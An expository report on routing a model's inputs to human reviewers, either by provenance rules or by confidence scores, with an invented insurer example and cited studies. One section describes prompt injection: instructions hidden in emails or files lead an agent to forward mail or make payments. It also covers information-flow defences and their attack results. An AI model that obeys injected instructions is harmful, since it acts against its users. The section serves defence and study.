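# Routing inputs to human reviewers by provenance rules or by learned uncertainty

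## The routing decision and how it is measured

Organizations that use a machine-learning model to make decisions in bulk usually have people check some of its answers. The model is fast and mostly right, but nobody knows in advance which inputs it will get wrong. Checking everything would catch the errors but cancel the savings that justified the model, so some rule has to pick out the inputs that a person will see. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) give the example of online fraud detection, where a model processes most of the day's thousands of purchases and analysts, who have little time, step in on a small fraction, perhaps 5%.

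Deferral means handing an input to a person instead of acting on the model's answer. The router is whatever decides, for each input, whether to defer. It can use two kinds of evidence, metadata and confidence. Metadata is the facts on record about an input apart from its content, such as source, format, device or date. The metadata that matters most here is provenance, which is where an input came from and how it reached the system. Confidence is a score that the system computes for how likely its own answer is to be right. For a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, the score is usually the probability the model assigns to that label.

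### Ten thousand claims a day

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day, and a model decides whether to pay each one. Claimants submit a web form, a scan of a paper form, or a phone photo of one. The insurer counts a claim as low-confidence when the model's score falls below a fixed threshold. The figures in the table are invented, and the report uses this insurer as an example throughout.

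| Source | Claims | Low-confidence claims | Errors in these | High-confidence claims | Errors in these | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web forms | 7,000 | 500 | 50 | 6,500 | 90 | 140 |
| Scans | 2,000 | 300 | 120 | 1,700 | 80 | 200 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 800 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 270 | 9,000 | 370 | 640 |

The reviewers have time for 1,000 claims. We assume for now that they always reach the right answer, so any error on a claim they see counts as caught. Real reviewers make mistakes, so we will have to drop this assumption later.

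Each row of the table is a slice, a subset of inputs that share a metadata value or some other describable property. Coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers itself. If 1,000 of the 10,000 claims go to reviewers, coverage is 90% and the deferral rate is the remaining 10%. Selective risk is the error rate on the inputs that the model answers itself. If the insurer deferred nothing, selective risk would be 640 in 10,000, or 6.4%. If it deferred 1,000 claims at random, the reviewers would catch about 64 errors, but about 576 would remain among the other 9,000 claims, so selective risk would still be 6.4%. A router is useful only to the extent that it reduces selective risk more than random deferral does.

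These measures come from research on selective classification, in which a model abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term for what earlier work had called classification with a reject option. Their definitions of coverage and risk apply to any method of selecting inputs, including a rule based only on a claim's source, so they can be used to evaluate every router discussed here.

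A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The insurer's model is right on 730 of the 1,000 low-confidence claims (73%) and 8,630 of the 9,000 high-confidence claims (95.9%). If it reported 0.73 for every claim in the first group and 0.959 for every claim in the second, it would be calibrated, at least over the day's claims as a whole. The 370 errors in the second group are confident errors, meaning wrong answers given with confidence above the deferral threshold. A router that checks only whether a claim falls above or below the threshold cannot distinguish these errors from the 8,630 right answers in the same group.

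### Chow's rule

When is it worth spending a reviewer's time on a particular input? Let p be the probability that the model's answer to it is right, and let the cost of a wrong answer be 1. Acting on the model's answer then has an expected cost of 1 − p, since the insurer loses 1 with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise. Deferring costs c, the price of a review in the same unit, whatever the model would have answered. Deferral is the cheaper course when

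1 − p > c,

which is the same as p < 1 − c. If a wrong decision costs the insurer $400 on average and a review costs $20, then c is 0.05, and a claim should go to a person whenever the model has less than a 95% chance of being right about it.

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived at the Burroughs Corporation in 1957 for machines that read magnetic-ink numerals on checks and other business documents. Each magnetized character passed a read head, and the machine compared the resulting signal with its information about each possible character. Worn print and electrical noise made some signals ambiguous, so Chow added a channel for rejecting them. Chow returned to the rule at IBM in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which gives "rescan or manual inspection" as the destination for rejects.

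Chow's costs were more general than a single c. The 1957 paper allowed a different cost for every kind of mistake, on the ground that recording a four as an asterisk may do less harm than recording it as a nine. The 1970 paper simplified this to one cost for an error (W_e), one for a reject (W_r) and one for a right answer (W_c). Answering then costs p × W_c + (1 − p) × W_e in expectation. Setting this against W_r and rearranging gives deferral when

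1 − p > (W_r − W_c) / (W_e − W_c).

The fraction on the right is c. It is how much more a review costs than a right answer, divided by how much more an error costs than a right answer.

Chow proved several properties of this rule in 1970. Every input that the model answers has an error probability of at most c, so selective risk cannot exceed c either. Lowering c slightly sends to review the inputs whose error probability was just below the old c, so each additional review removes about c errors. As c falls, each further review removes fewer errors, and removing the last few takes a great many reviews. Most reviews near the threshold also turn out to be unnecessary, because at p = 0.9 the model would have been right nine times in ten.

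An office with a fixed staff does not really choose c. It has a number of claims that it can review. Chow covered this case as early as 1957, by showing that a threshold of the same form minimizes errors for a given rejection rate. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, set out the equivalence for cascades, in which a cheap model passes some inputs on to an expensive one. Under mild conditions, any cap on the deferral rate corresponds to some cost c that leads to the same decisions. The insurer can therefore rank its claims by p and send the 1,000 with the lowest values to its reviewers. (The optimal rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues also counts the accuracy of whoever receives the deferred input, which makes no difference to the ranking while the reviewers are always right.)

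All of this assumes that p is known, but in practice it has to be estimated. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejects once the estimated probabilities contain errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class. The estimates are likely to be worse for some inputs than for others. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) separates ambiguity rejection, for inputs in regions where the right label is unclear, from novelty rejection, for inputs in regions with little or no training data. A smudged numeral that might be a 3 or an 8 is ambiguous, while a claim form in a layout absent from the model's training data is novel, which leaves the model little basis for estimating p.

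The value of p, the chance that the model is right, depends on what information the router uses. It is 0.70 if the router knows only that a claim is a photograph, and 0.73 if it knows only that the model's confidence was low. Both figures can be correct for the same claim. When Chow's rule is applied to the error rates of the three sources, with c anywhere between 0.10 and 0.30, it defers every photograph and nothing else. When it is applied to the error rates of the two confidence groups, with c between about 0.04 and 0.27, it defers every low-confidence claim and nothing else. The rule does not specify what information p should be based on, although people often cite Chow in support of confidence thresholds.

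### The risk-coverage curve

Each threshold setting gives one value of coverage and one of selective risk. Plotting selective risk against coverage across all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. At full coverage, selective risk equals the model's ordinary error rate, and with a good score it falls as coverage shrinks. It may not reach zero at any useful coverage. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied classifiers that must make no errors on the inputs they accept. For linear classifiers, they constructed a distribution of inputs on which a learner can guarantee this only by rejecting every input.

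There are two ways to use such a curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models. In the first, the designer sets the highest tolerable selective risk and looks for the greatest coverage. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) addresses this problem for a network that is already trained, by finding a selection function that meets a target risk with high probability. In the second, the designer sets the lowest acceptable coverage and looks for the smallest risk. The insurer, with its 1,000 reviews, has the second problem. Researchers also often report the area under the whole curve, which averages over every threshold. This is convenient for comparing methods in general but of limited use to an office that will only work near 90% coverage, because the method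 with the smaller area can still have the higher risk there.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure routers against a perfect ordering, which accepts all of the model's right answers before any of its wrong ones. This ordering gives the lowest possible selective risk at each coverage. If the model's accuracy on all inputs is a, a perfect ordering makes no errors at any coverage up to a. Above that, it must accept some wrong answers, and accuracy on the accepted inputs is a divided by coverage. The insurer's model has an accuracy of 93.6%, so at 90% coverage a perfect ordering would reduce selective risk to zero. The 1,000 inputs sent to reviewers would include all 640 errors and 360 right answers.

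Real scores fall well short of a perfect ordering of a model's answers. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) trained a question-answering model on one dataset and tested it on an even mixture of questions from that dataset and another. With a threshold on its top probability, the model could answer 48% of the questions while keeping 80% accuracy on those it answered. A perfect ordering of the same answers would have let it answer 75% at that accuracy.

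Rabanser and Papernot trace the shortfall to several causes. Some inputs are inherently uncertain, a weak model adds errors of its own, and the score may rank inputs in the wrong order. The threshold is also set using finite data. The rest of the shortfall comes from imperfect training and from differences between the data used to tune the system and the data it now receives. Of these causes, a router's designer can most directly change the ranking.

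Recalibrating the model mostly leaves the claims in the same order, because the usual corrections stretch or compress the whole scale of scores. When a correction preserves the order, reviewers receive the same 1,000 claims as before at a fixed deferral rate. Rabanser and Papernot found that such corrections do little to close the gap, and that improvement has to come from methods that reorder the inputs. Kamath and colleagues similarly note that selective prediction depends on relative confidence, while calibration error depends on absolute confidence.

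Calibration matters much more when an office uses a cost to decide which inputs to defer. If the insurer compares 1 − p with a c of 0.05, and the model reports 0.97 on claims where it is right only 80% of the time, the insurer will keep claims that it ought to defer. Heng and Soh (2025) also prove in *Know When to Abstain* that ranking by top probability is optimal when the model is calibrated, but they concede that modern neural classifiers tend not to be. That result applies to a mixed stream of claims only if the score matches the chance of being right on each claim, which is a much stronger requirement than matching on average over the day.

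### Photographs or low-confidence claims

The insurer has two simple policies available: send the reviewers every photograph, or send them every low-confidence claim. Either policy fills the 1,000 review places exactly.

Sending all the photographs to reviewers catches 300 errors and leaves 340 among the 9,000 claims that the model decides, for a selective risk of 3.8%. Sending all the low-confidence claims catches 270 errors and leaves 370, for a selective risk of 4.1%. Each policy catches more than four times as many errors as choosing claims at random would, but fewer than half of all errors.

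Both policies send the 200 low-confidence photographs to review and catch the 100 errors there, so they differ only in how they use the other 800 reviews. The photograph policy uses them on photographs about which the model was confident and catches 200 more errors. The confidence policy uses them on low-confidence web forms and scans and catches 170 more. If the model had made only 160 errors on those photographs, the confidence policy would have caught more errors overall. A router that used both source and confidence might beat either policy. Which policy an insurer should adopt depends on which numbers are realistic, for instance how often a model is confidently wrong on a poor source and how long such a pattern lasts.

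People who build these systems take roughly three approaches to routing. The first uses provenance rules, which are written rules that defer inputs by source, format or other metadata. Builders study the model's past errors, find the slices where they cluster, and write rules for those slices, such as sending photographs to a person. The second approach routes by the model's confidence, and the work goes into improving the confidence score and choosing a threshold. The third, known as learning to defer, trains the router on examples of where the model and the human were right or wrong. Leitão and colleagues credit its introduction to Madras and colleagues in 2018, who objected that a confidence threshold ignores the person downstream. That person may do no better than the model on some of the inputs it is unsure about, and the review time would be better used elsewhere. Suppose an insurer's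 model reports 97% confidence on a photographed claim. Under the photograph rule, a reviewer sees the claim. Under a 95% threshold, the insurer acts on the model's answer without review. With a trained router, the outcome depends on how the model and the reviewers did on similar claims in the past.

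## The case for routing by source and format

The insurer's simple rule sends every photographed claim to a reviewer. Most of the work comes before writing the rule, because the insurer has to find out where its model makes errors and how sure it can be about them.

### Making a rule

Routing by source and format starts with recording metadata when a claim arrives. If a clerk later converts a phone photo to the same PDF format as a scan, nobody can tell the two apart. The intake record should therefore hold the channel, original format, device and date, even if some of these have no use yet.

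Next, the insurer draws an audit sample by choosing claims at random, regardless of how the router would have handled them. A person checks the model's answer to each. The reviewers' ordinary work can't replace this audit, because under a confidence threshold they see only low-confidence claims and would never see the 370 confident errors.

How many claims should the sample contain? If a slice has a true error rate of p and reviewers check n of its claims, the measured rate will fall within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p about 95% of the time. To measure an error rate of 10% to within 3 points, the insurer sets this expression equal to 0.03 and solves for n:

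n = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384.

The insurer's scans have an error rate of 10%, so the insurer needs about 384 checked scans. Scans make up a fifth of all claims, so a sample from the whole stream would need about 1,920 claims to include that many, and 3,840 to include 384 photographs. Sampling each source separately takes only 1,152 checks (three samples of 384), or about 38 a day for a month.

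The insurer then computes the error rate of each slice with an interval around it. The simple margin above breaks down for small samples. If reviewers find no errors in 50 claims, it gives an error rate of exactly zero with no uncertainty at all. The Wilson score interval avoids this. For a measured rate r, its limits are

(r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For no errors in 50 claims, it runs from 0 to about 7%. A rough figure is often enough to decide. If reviewers find 30 errors in 100 photographs, the interval runs from about 22% to 40%, and an insurer that wants to defer every slice with an error rate above 20% can stop there.

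These intervals are valid only if the analyst looked at one slice. If an analyst examines 100 slices that all have the model's average error rate, two or three will probably have a 95% interval entirely above the average by chance. One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% of misses among the 100 slices, which raises z from 1.96 to about 3.48 and the required sample from 384 to about 1,200 per slice. Another is to search for bad slices in one sample and measure the few candidates again in a fresh one. This usually takes fewer checks because most slices drop out after the search.

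Chow's rule sets the cut-off at 5%, given the insurer's review and error costs. The error rates for scans and photographs are both above that, but deferring both would mean 3,000 reviews a day, and the insurer's reviewers have time for only 1,000. The insurer therefore has to raise the cut-off until only photographs are deferred.

The last step is to write down the rule, the evidence for it, the date of the audit and a default for claims that match no rule, such as those from a new source. In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) ask that a rule that lets an input skip review also state which cases it covers, which failures its automatic checks can and cannot detect, and how to reverse it.

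Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed two rules of this kind against records of past human decisions. The first let AI-written code changes skip review if they touched only documentation. Combined with reusing earlier decisions on identical cases, it avoided 8.5% of reviews, and the human had decided differently in about 1% of those. The second rule let short machine-translated passages skip review if they came from subject areas declared low-risk and passed checks on glossary terms and structure. Human translators had edited about 63% of the additional passages that this rule released. Some of those edits may only have polished correct sentences, so 63% is not an error rate. Still, checking 50 of the passages would have been enough to show that the "low-risk" label was wrong. Because the log recorded which rule had released each passage, they could trace the added disagreement to this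 rule.

### Automated slice search

An analyst can compare three sources by hand. Nine yes-or-no fields in the intake record, taken singly and in pairs, already produce 162 slices. A program can search these slices, but it needs a way to rank them. Ranking by error rate alone would put tiny slices at the top, including single claims that the model happened to get wrong.

SliceLine, an algorithm that Sagadeeva and Boehm published in 2021, balances error against size. Its score for a slice is

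a × (slice error rate / average error rate − 1) − (1 − a) × (n / slice size − 1),

where n is now the number of inputs in the whole dataset and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The whole dataset scores zero. A higher error rate raises the score, and a smaller slice lowers it. With a set to 0.95, the insurer's photographs score about 3.1, scans 0.3 and web forms −0.7. A slice of 20 claims with 12 errors has twice the error rate of photographs but scores about −17, because a rule for 20 claims a day would hardly affect the total.

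The search needs metadata, which many image collections lack. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, to tag each image with attributes such as "wearing a hat", and then ran SliceLine on the tags. Some of CLIP's tags are wrong, so a slice can include images that don't belong in it, which usually makes a bad slice look better than it is.

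Their correction works as follows. Let q be the share of images with the tag that really have the attribute, and r the share of images without the tag that really lack it. People estimate both by checking 60 images per attribute. The error rate among tagged images is then a mixture of two true rates, weighted q and 1 − q, and the error rate among untagged images is a mixture of the same two rates with different weights. Solving the two equations gives

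true slice error = (r × tagged error − (1 − q) × untagged error) / (q + r − 1).

Suppose the insurer had not recorded formats and used a program to guess which claims were photographs. If q is 0.80, r is 0.95, and the error rates are 24.8% for tagged claims and 5.1% for the rest, the formula gives 30%, the true error rate for photographs. When q + r is close to 1, the tags carry almost no information, so the method discards the slice.

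Gannamaneni and colleagues tested this on 202,599 photographs of celebrities, with a classifier that should have recognized a person in each one. For women in hats, the error rate was 38% according to the raw tags, 61% after correction and 69% according to the dataset's own human-made labels. The correction can also overshoot. For people in hats without beards, it gave 69% when the true figure was 51%. The formula assumes that the classifier's errors are unrelated to CLIP's tagging mistakes, which their experiments showed is not always true. A sample of 60 also leaves a margin of error of about 10 points either way if q comes out at 80%. Recording the format at intake avoids most of these problems.

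Other search methods use no metadata. They group inputs that a neural network represents in similar ways and that the model tends to get wrong, and a person then has to say what the inputs in each group have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this. They showed 15 participants, all students with some knowledge of machine learning, groups of images from two such methods and from a baseline that picked misclassified images at random. The participants described where they thought the model was failing. The researchers then found new images that fitted each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 points lower than on the object class as a whole.

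Of the 136 testable descriptions, 51% were correct. The share was 73% for one method, 49% for the other and 35% for the random baseline, and only the first method was clearly ahead of the baseline. How well a description fitted its group barely predicted whether it was correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 displayed images were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups found by the two methods. Three participants saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

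The likely cause is that these methods select images by looking for errors. A group may therefore consist of the few snowy street scenes that the model got wrong, even though it handles most snowy scenes well. A rule that deferred all "snowy scenes" would then waste reviews. Treating the description as a hypothesis and drawing a fresh audit sample from everything that fits it would avoid this. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) points out a related problem, that many methods get their descriptions from a second model that has no connection to how the first one reaches its answers. Its alternative works only on models that first predict human-readable concepts and base their answers on those. A slice like "photographs" has neither problem, because the intake record shows which claims belong to it.

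### Rules that people can check

Supporters of written rules most often argue that people can read them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper about AI systems that take actions, lists several advantages of explicit policies. People can explain a decision by pointing to a stated rule, and they can check the rules against a specification without waiting for failures. If they add a restriction, everything the old rules excluded stays excluded. Likewise, a claimant whose photographed insurance claim waits two days for a reviewer can learn the reason and object that pictures from recent phones are as clear as scans. The insurer can then test the objection with an audit sample of claims from recent phones.

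A study of kidney transplants illustrates what people might find when they read the rules. In the United States, transplant organizations offer a deceased donor's kidney to patients in a fixed order, but staff may depart from the order if they expect the kidney to deteriorate before anyone accepts it. In *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?*, Pollack, Daillak and colleagues (2026) used past offers to predict the probability p that a patient would accept a given kidney within the first 100 offers. If keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order carries a penalty of 1, and departing from the order needlessly carries a penalty of β, the normal order is better when 1 − p < βp, or p > 1/(1 + β). They set β at 0.5, so the threshold was two-thirds.

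Their rules sort kidneys by medical facts about the donor instead of by source, but the method resembles the one for provenance rules. The rules came from two models, a decision tree and a simplified version of a random forest, which combines many trees. Each rule got a 99% Wilson interval, computed on kidneys held back from training. A model recommended an action only if the whole interval lay above or below two-thirds. If neither model recommended an action, or the two disagreed, the system deferred to human experts. It deferred on 6.5% of 21,574 test kidneys, with a more complex model standing in for the experts. Using readable rules made the average cost of a decision 9.1% higher than using the complex model alone.

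The system used 113 rules to decide what to do with more than 20,000 kidneys, so a reviewer could check the rules instead of each kidney. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare each rule with medical literature. The agent recommended keeping 62 rules (decide), referring the kidneys under 43 others to physicians (defer) and considering the opposite action for 8 (deviate). One of those 8 rules covered kidneys with good overall quality scores but very high creatinine, a sign of acute injury. Such kidneys were hard to place in the historical data, so the rule sent them out of order. The agent cited recent studies in which acute injury alone did not make transplanted kidneys fail sooner. If all of the agent's recommendations were sound, 81% of the test kidneys could still go through without individual review.

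No clinician has confirmed the audit, and the agent chose both the literature and the criteria itself. Still, the eight rules illustrate a weakness of learning from records. A rule can accurately reproduce past decisions that were mistaken, and further measurement against the same records won't reveal the mistake. Someone who knows about kidneys has to read the rule to find it.

Supporters also point out that a provenance rule applies before the model runs. The insurer can send photographs straight to reviewers without paying for the model's answer, and it can plan staffing from the number of photographs that arrive. Blur or glare that causes the model to make an error about a claim can also distort the model's score for its own reliability. The rule catches these errors because it sends every photograph to a reviewer, whatever the score. However, it ignores any useful information in the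 score.

### Trust labels in AI agents

The strictest rules of this type govern AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email client or a payment system. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or a web page, and an agent that reads them may follow them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits from outside it, as an operating system does with an ordinary program. One way to do this is information-flow control, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts what the agent may do with it. Unlike the insurer's rule, which relies on average error rates, information-flow control does not use error rates at all, and a single untrusted sentence can be enough to block a payment.

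*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft. It labels the user's request as trusted and labels data that outsiders could have written, such as the body of an email, as untrusted. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its output, so the output gets the least trusted label of anything the model has read. A second set of labels records who may see each piece of data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that draws on both.

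Before each tool call, a separate program compares the labels with a policy. A typical policy allows a payment only if the decision to pay came from trusted data. Suppose a user asks for a summary of recent emails, and one contains an instruction to send the user's mail to a stranger. Once the model has read that email, everything it proposes carries the untrusted label, so the program refuses to send the message.

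A strict policy would make the agent useless once it read its first email, so FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model. It stores the text under a name that the main model can use without seeing the contents, for instance to forward an email. If the task requires reading the text, a second language model with no access to tools can summarize it, and FIDES hides the summary in the same way.

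Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Against an ordinary agent running GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded, but none did with policy checks switched on. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
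|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding untrusted text recovered some of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o handled the named variables badly. With the stronger reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

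These figures count a blocked action as a failure. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, consider this unfair because many deployed agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, while an agent with trust labels has to ask only when an action breaks the policy. They therefore counted approvals. They also built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES that tells the main model about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning.

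On AgentDojo with the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked about every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average for the tasks it completed. Adding labels reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. Without approvals, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks, FIDES 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%).

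The results on WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, were better still. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and blocked every attack, while attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the site. The WASP tasks are easy in that the agent only has to post a comment or upvote a post, and it can do both without reading anything an outsider wrote.

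The savings apply only to approvals that exist for security. An agent that has read only trusted data can still misunderstand a request and pay the wrong supplier, even if all its labels are correct. Kolluri and colleagues accept this limit. A company that also relies on approvals to catch the model's own mistakes would have to keep them. The guarantee against attacks also depends on correct labels, so a forged source defeats it.

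### The objection that rules are coarse

A rule based on source treats all inputs from that source alike. The insurer's photograph rule uses 700 of its 1,000 daily reviews on claims that the model got right. In agents the problem grows as the agent works, because each output inherits the labels of everything that went into it. After a few steps almost everything is labeled untrusted, and the labels no longer help tell inputs apart. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion and counts it among the approach's unsolved problems. The table above shows its effect, with labels and checks reducing the ordinary agent's success on Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

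One reply is to let a person endorse data once instead of approving each action that follows from it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with a ten-item to-do list. If the agent reads the email as untrusted text, a person has to approve ten actions. In PRUDENTIA, the agent can ask the user to endorse the email first, and then it carries out all ten without asking again. This saves nine interruptions, but a user who overlooks a malicious eleventh item when endorsing the email has approved that too. The approval counts for PRUDENTIA come from runs without attacks, so they do not measure how often people would make this mistake.

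The other reply is to make the labels narrower. FIDES can label each field of a record separately, so that the agent sees the date and amount of a bank transaction but not the description, which the other party wrote. A label can also reflect how much information the data could carry. If the second model can answer only yes or no when asked whether an email requests a meeting, an attacker can influence only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept such an answer even though it comes from an untrusted email. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a digital signature might justify a more lenient label, for instance on documentation from a known developer, but cautions that a signature proves origin, not safety.

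The insurer can narrow its rule the same way, by splitting photographs by phone model or type of claim, but it would then need enough checked claims for each new slice. Ten phone models at 384 checks each would take 3,840 checks, almost four full days of its reviewers' time, and small slices might not supply that many claims before the phones go out of use.

Narrower labels do not help when an agent's next step depends on free text from an untrusted source. Costa and colleagues found that 44% of the banking tasks in AgentDojo depended on such text. Many banking tasks ask the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. FIDES blocks the payment, which Costa and colleagues count as the intended result because an attacker who wanted money would put a false instruction in such a file.

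## The case for routing by the model's confidence

The main argument for routing by confidence is that the score separates hard inputs from easy ones within a single source, so reviewers can check smudged scans and skip clean ones. The insurer's model is wrong on 40% of the scans where its confidence is low and on fewer than 5% of the others. For web forms, the rates are 10% and 1.4%.

Confidence also requires no metadata. The model computes it from the claim itself, so the insurer can use it for files of unknown origin and doesn't have to predict which category will cause trouble. The number of claims sent to review is also easy to adjust. If illness cuts the reviewers' capacity to 600 claims, the insurer lowers the threshold until only 600 fall below it. Under the photograph rule, the insurer would have to find a reason to let 400 photographs through without review.

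Moving the threshold works as intended only if the scores are in roughly the right order. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, proves that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy on the accepted inputs if, and only if, no band of scores is more accurate than everything above it. Suppose a model were right more often on claims scored between 0.90 and 0.95 than on claims scored above 0.95. An insurer that raised its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 would then send the more accurate band to reviewers and keep the less accurate one. The insurer could detect this before relying on the threshold by sorting an audit sample by score and comparing accuracy across the bands.

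### Where confidence comes from

A classifier first computes a number for each label, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If z_j is the logit for label j, its probability is

p_j = exp(z_j) / (sum of exp(z_k) over all labels k).

If "pay" has a logit of 3 and "refuse" a logit of 0, the probability of "pay" is 20.1/21.1, or about 95%. Using the largest of these probabilities as the confidence score requires no extra computation, because the model already computes it.

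An ensemble is a group of models that do the same job, such as five networks trained from different random starting settings. The insurer averages their probabilities. Suppose three networks put the probability of "pay" at 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, and the other two put it at 0.10. The average is 0.63, so the claim goes to a reviewer, although the first network alone would have given 0.99. The drawback is that the insurer has to train and run five models instead of one.

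Language models write text instead of choosing from a fixed list, but they also assign a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, have a language model judge whether an answer to a factual question is "True" or "False", and read off the probabilities of those two words at the point where the verdict appears. If p is the probability of "True", they measure uncertainty as the entropy

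−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is zero when the model is certain and highest when p is one half.

Some companies that sell access to a language model do not reveal its token probabilities. Their customers can instead estimate the model's confidence by asking it the same question ten times and counting how often the answers agree. This costs ten times as much, and a model that misreads a claim the same way every time will look certain.

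The customer can also ask the model to state its confidence. Researchers long considered these statements too high and too coarse, since models favor round numbers. But Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested up to 18 models on three benchmarks and found that when leading commercial models released since 2025 grade text, their stated confidence is now a better signal than their token probabilities. Hsiao improved it further by warning the model about overconfidence and having it debate its own verdict.

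### How close a score comes to a perfect ordering

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, is a common measure of how well a score orders answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Perfect ordering gives an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. The insurer's division into low and high confidence has an AUROC of 0.67.

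For years, researchers found it hard to improve on the top probability. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) compared it with several alternatives on 17 language datasets, using BERT, a small language model from 2018. One alternative ran the network up to 30 times with random parts switched off and combined the results. Others trained a second model to predict whether the first was right. Most of these methods did slightly better than the top probability on familiar data, but none was consistently and considerably better. On datasets designed to trick the model, they all did worse.

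In 2025, Rabanser and Papernot put a formal limit on how far a real selective classifier can fall short of the perfect ordering. At each coverage, the gap is the accuracy of the perfect ordering minus the accuracy actually achieved on the accepted inputs, or 4.1 percentage points for the insurer's confidence policy. They proved that

gap ≤ label noise + model weakness + ranking error + sampling error + residual.

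Label noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted inputs, and the residual covers imperfect training and changes in the data. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. The sum of the terms is an upper limit on the gap, which may be smaller. A stronger model often reduces several of the terms at once.

The ranking error compares the inputs that the score accepts with an ideal set of the same size, made up of the inputs on which the model is truly most likely to be right. It is the model's average chance of being right on the ideal set minus its average chance on the accepted inputs. The insurer's score ranks 800 photographs with a 25% error rate above 500 web forms with a 10% error rate. If reviewers checked 500 of those photographs instead of the 500 web forms, they would catch about 75 more errors.

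Temperature scaling, the most widely used correction for overconfidence, does little about this. It divides every logit by one number T, chosen using labeled examples that the model did not see in training. A T above 1 pulls all the probabilities closer together, so if a model reports 99% confidence but is right 90% of the time, its reported confidence can be brought near 90%. Setting T = 2 is the same as taking the square root of each probability and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

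Temperature scaling can change which of two claims has the higher score when there are three or more labels, but not when there are only two, such as "pay" and "refuse". If a model gives one claim probabilities of 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19, and another 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the first ranks higher. After scaling with T = 2, their top probabilities are 0.47 and 0.52, so the second ranks higher. These changes in ranking sometimes help a little, but they use only information already in the logits.

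Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling made all three better calibrated and left the gap nearly unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap most, because the average reorders the inputs. They also describe a test that trains a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model predicts them better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking can still improve.

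Later results mostly agree. *probly* (2026) compares uncertainty methods on the ImageNet image collection and finds that a single model's score remains highly competitive. The methods that beat it use ensembles, while "evidential" methods, which train one network to output a measure of its own uncertainty, do consistently worse. For language models, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports that combining entropy with a probe, a small model trained to predict whether an answer is right, generally works better than entropy alone.

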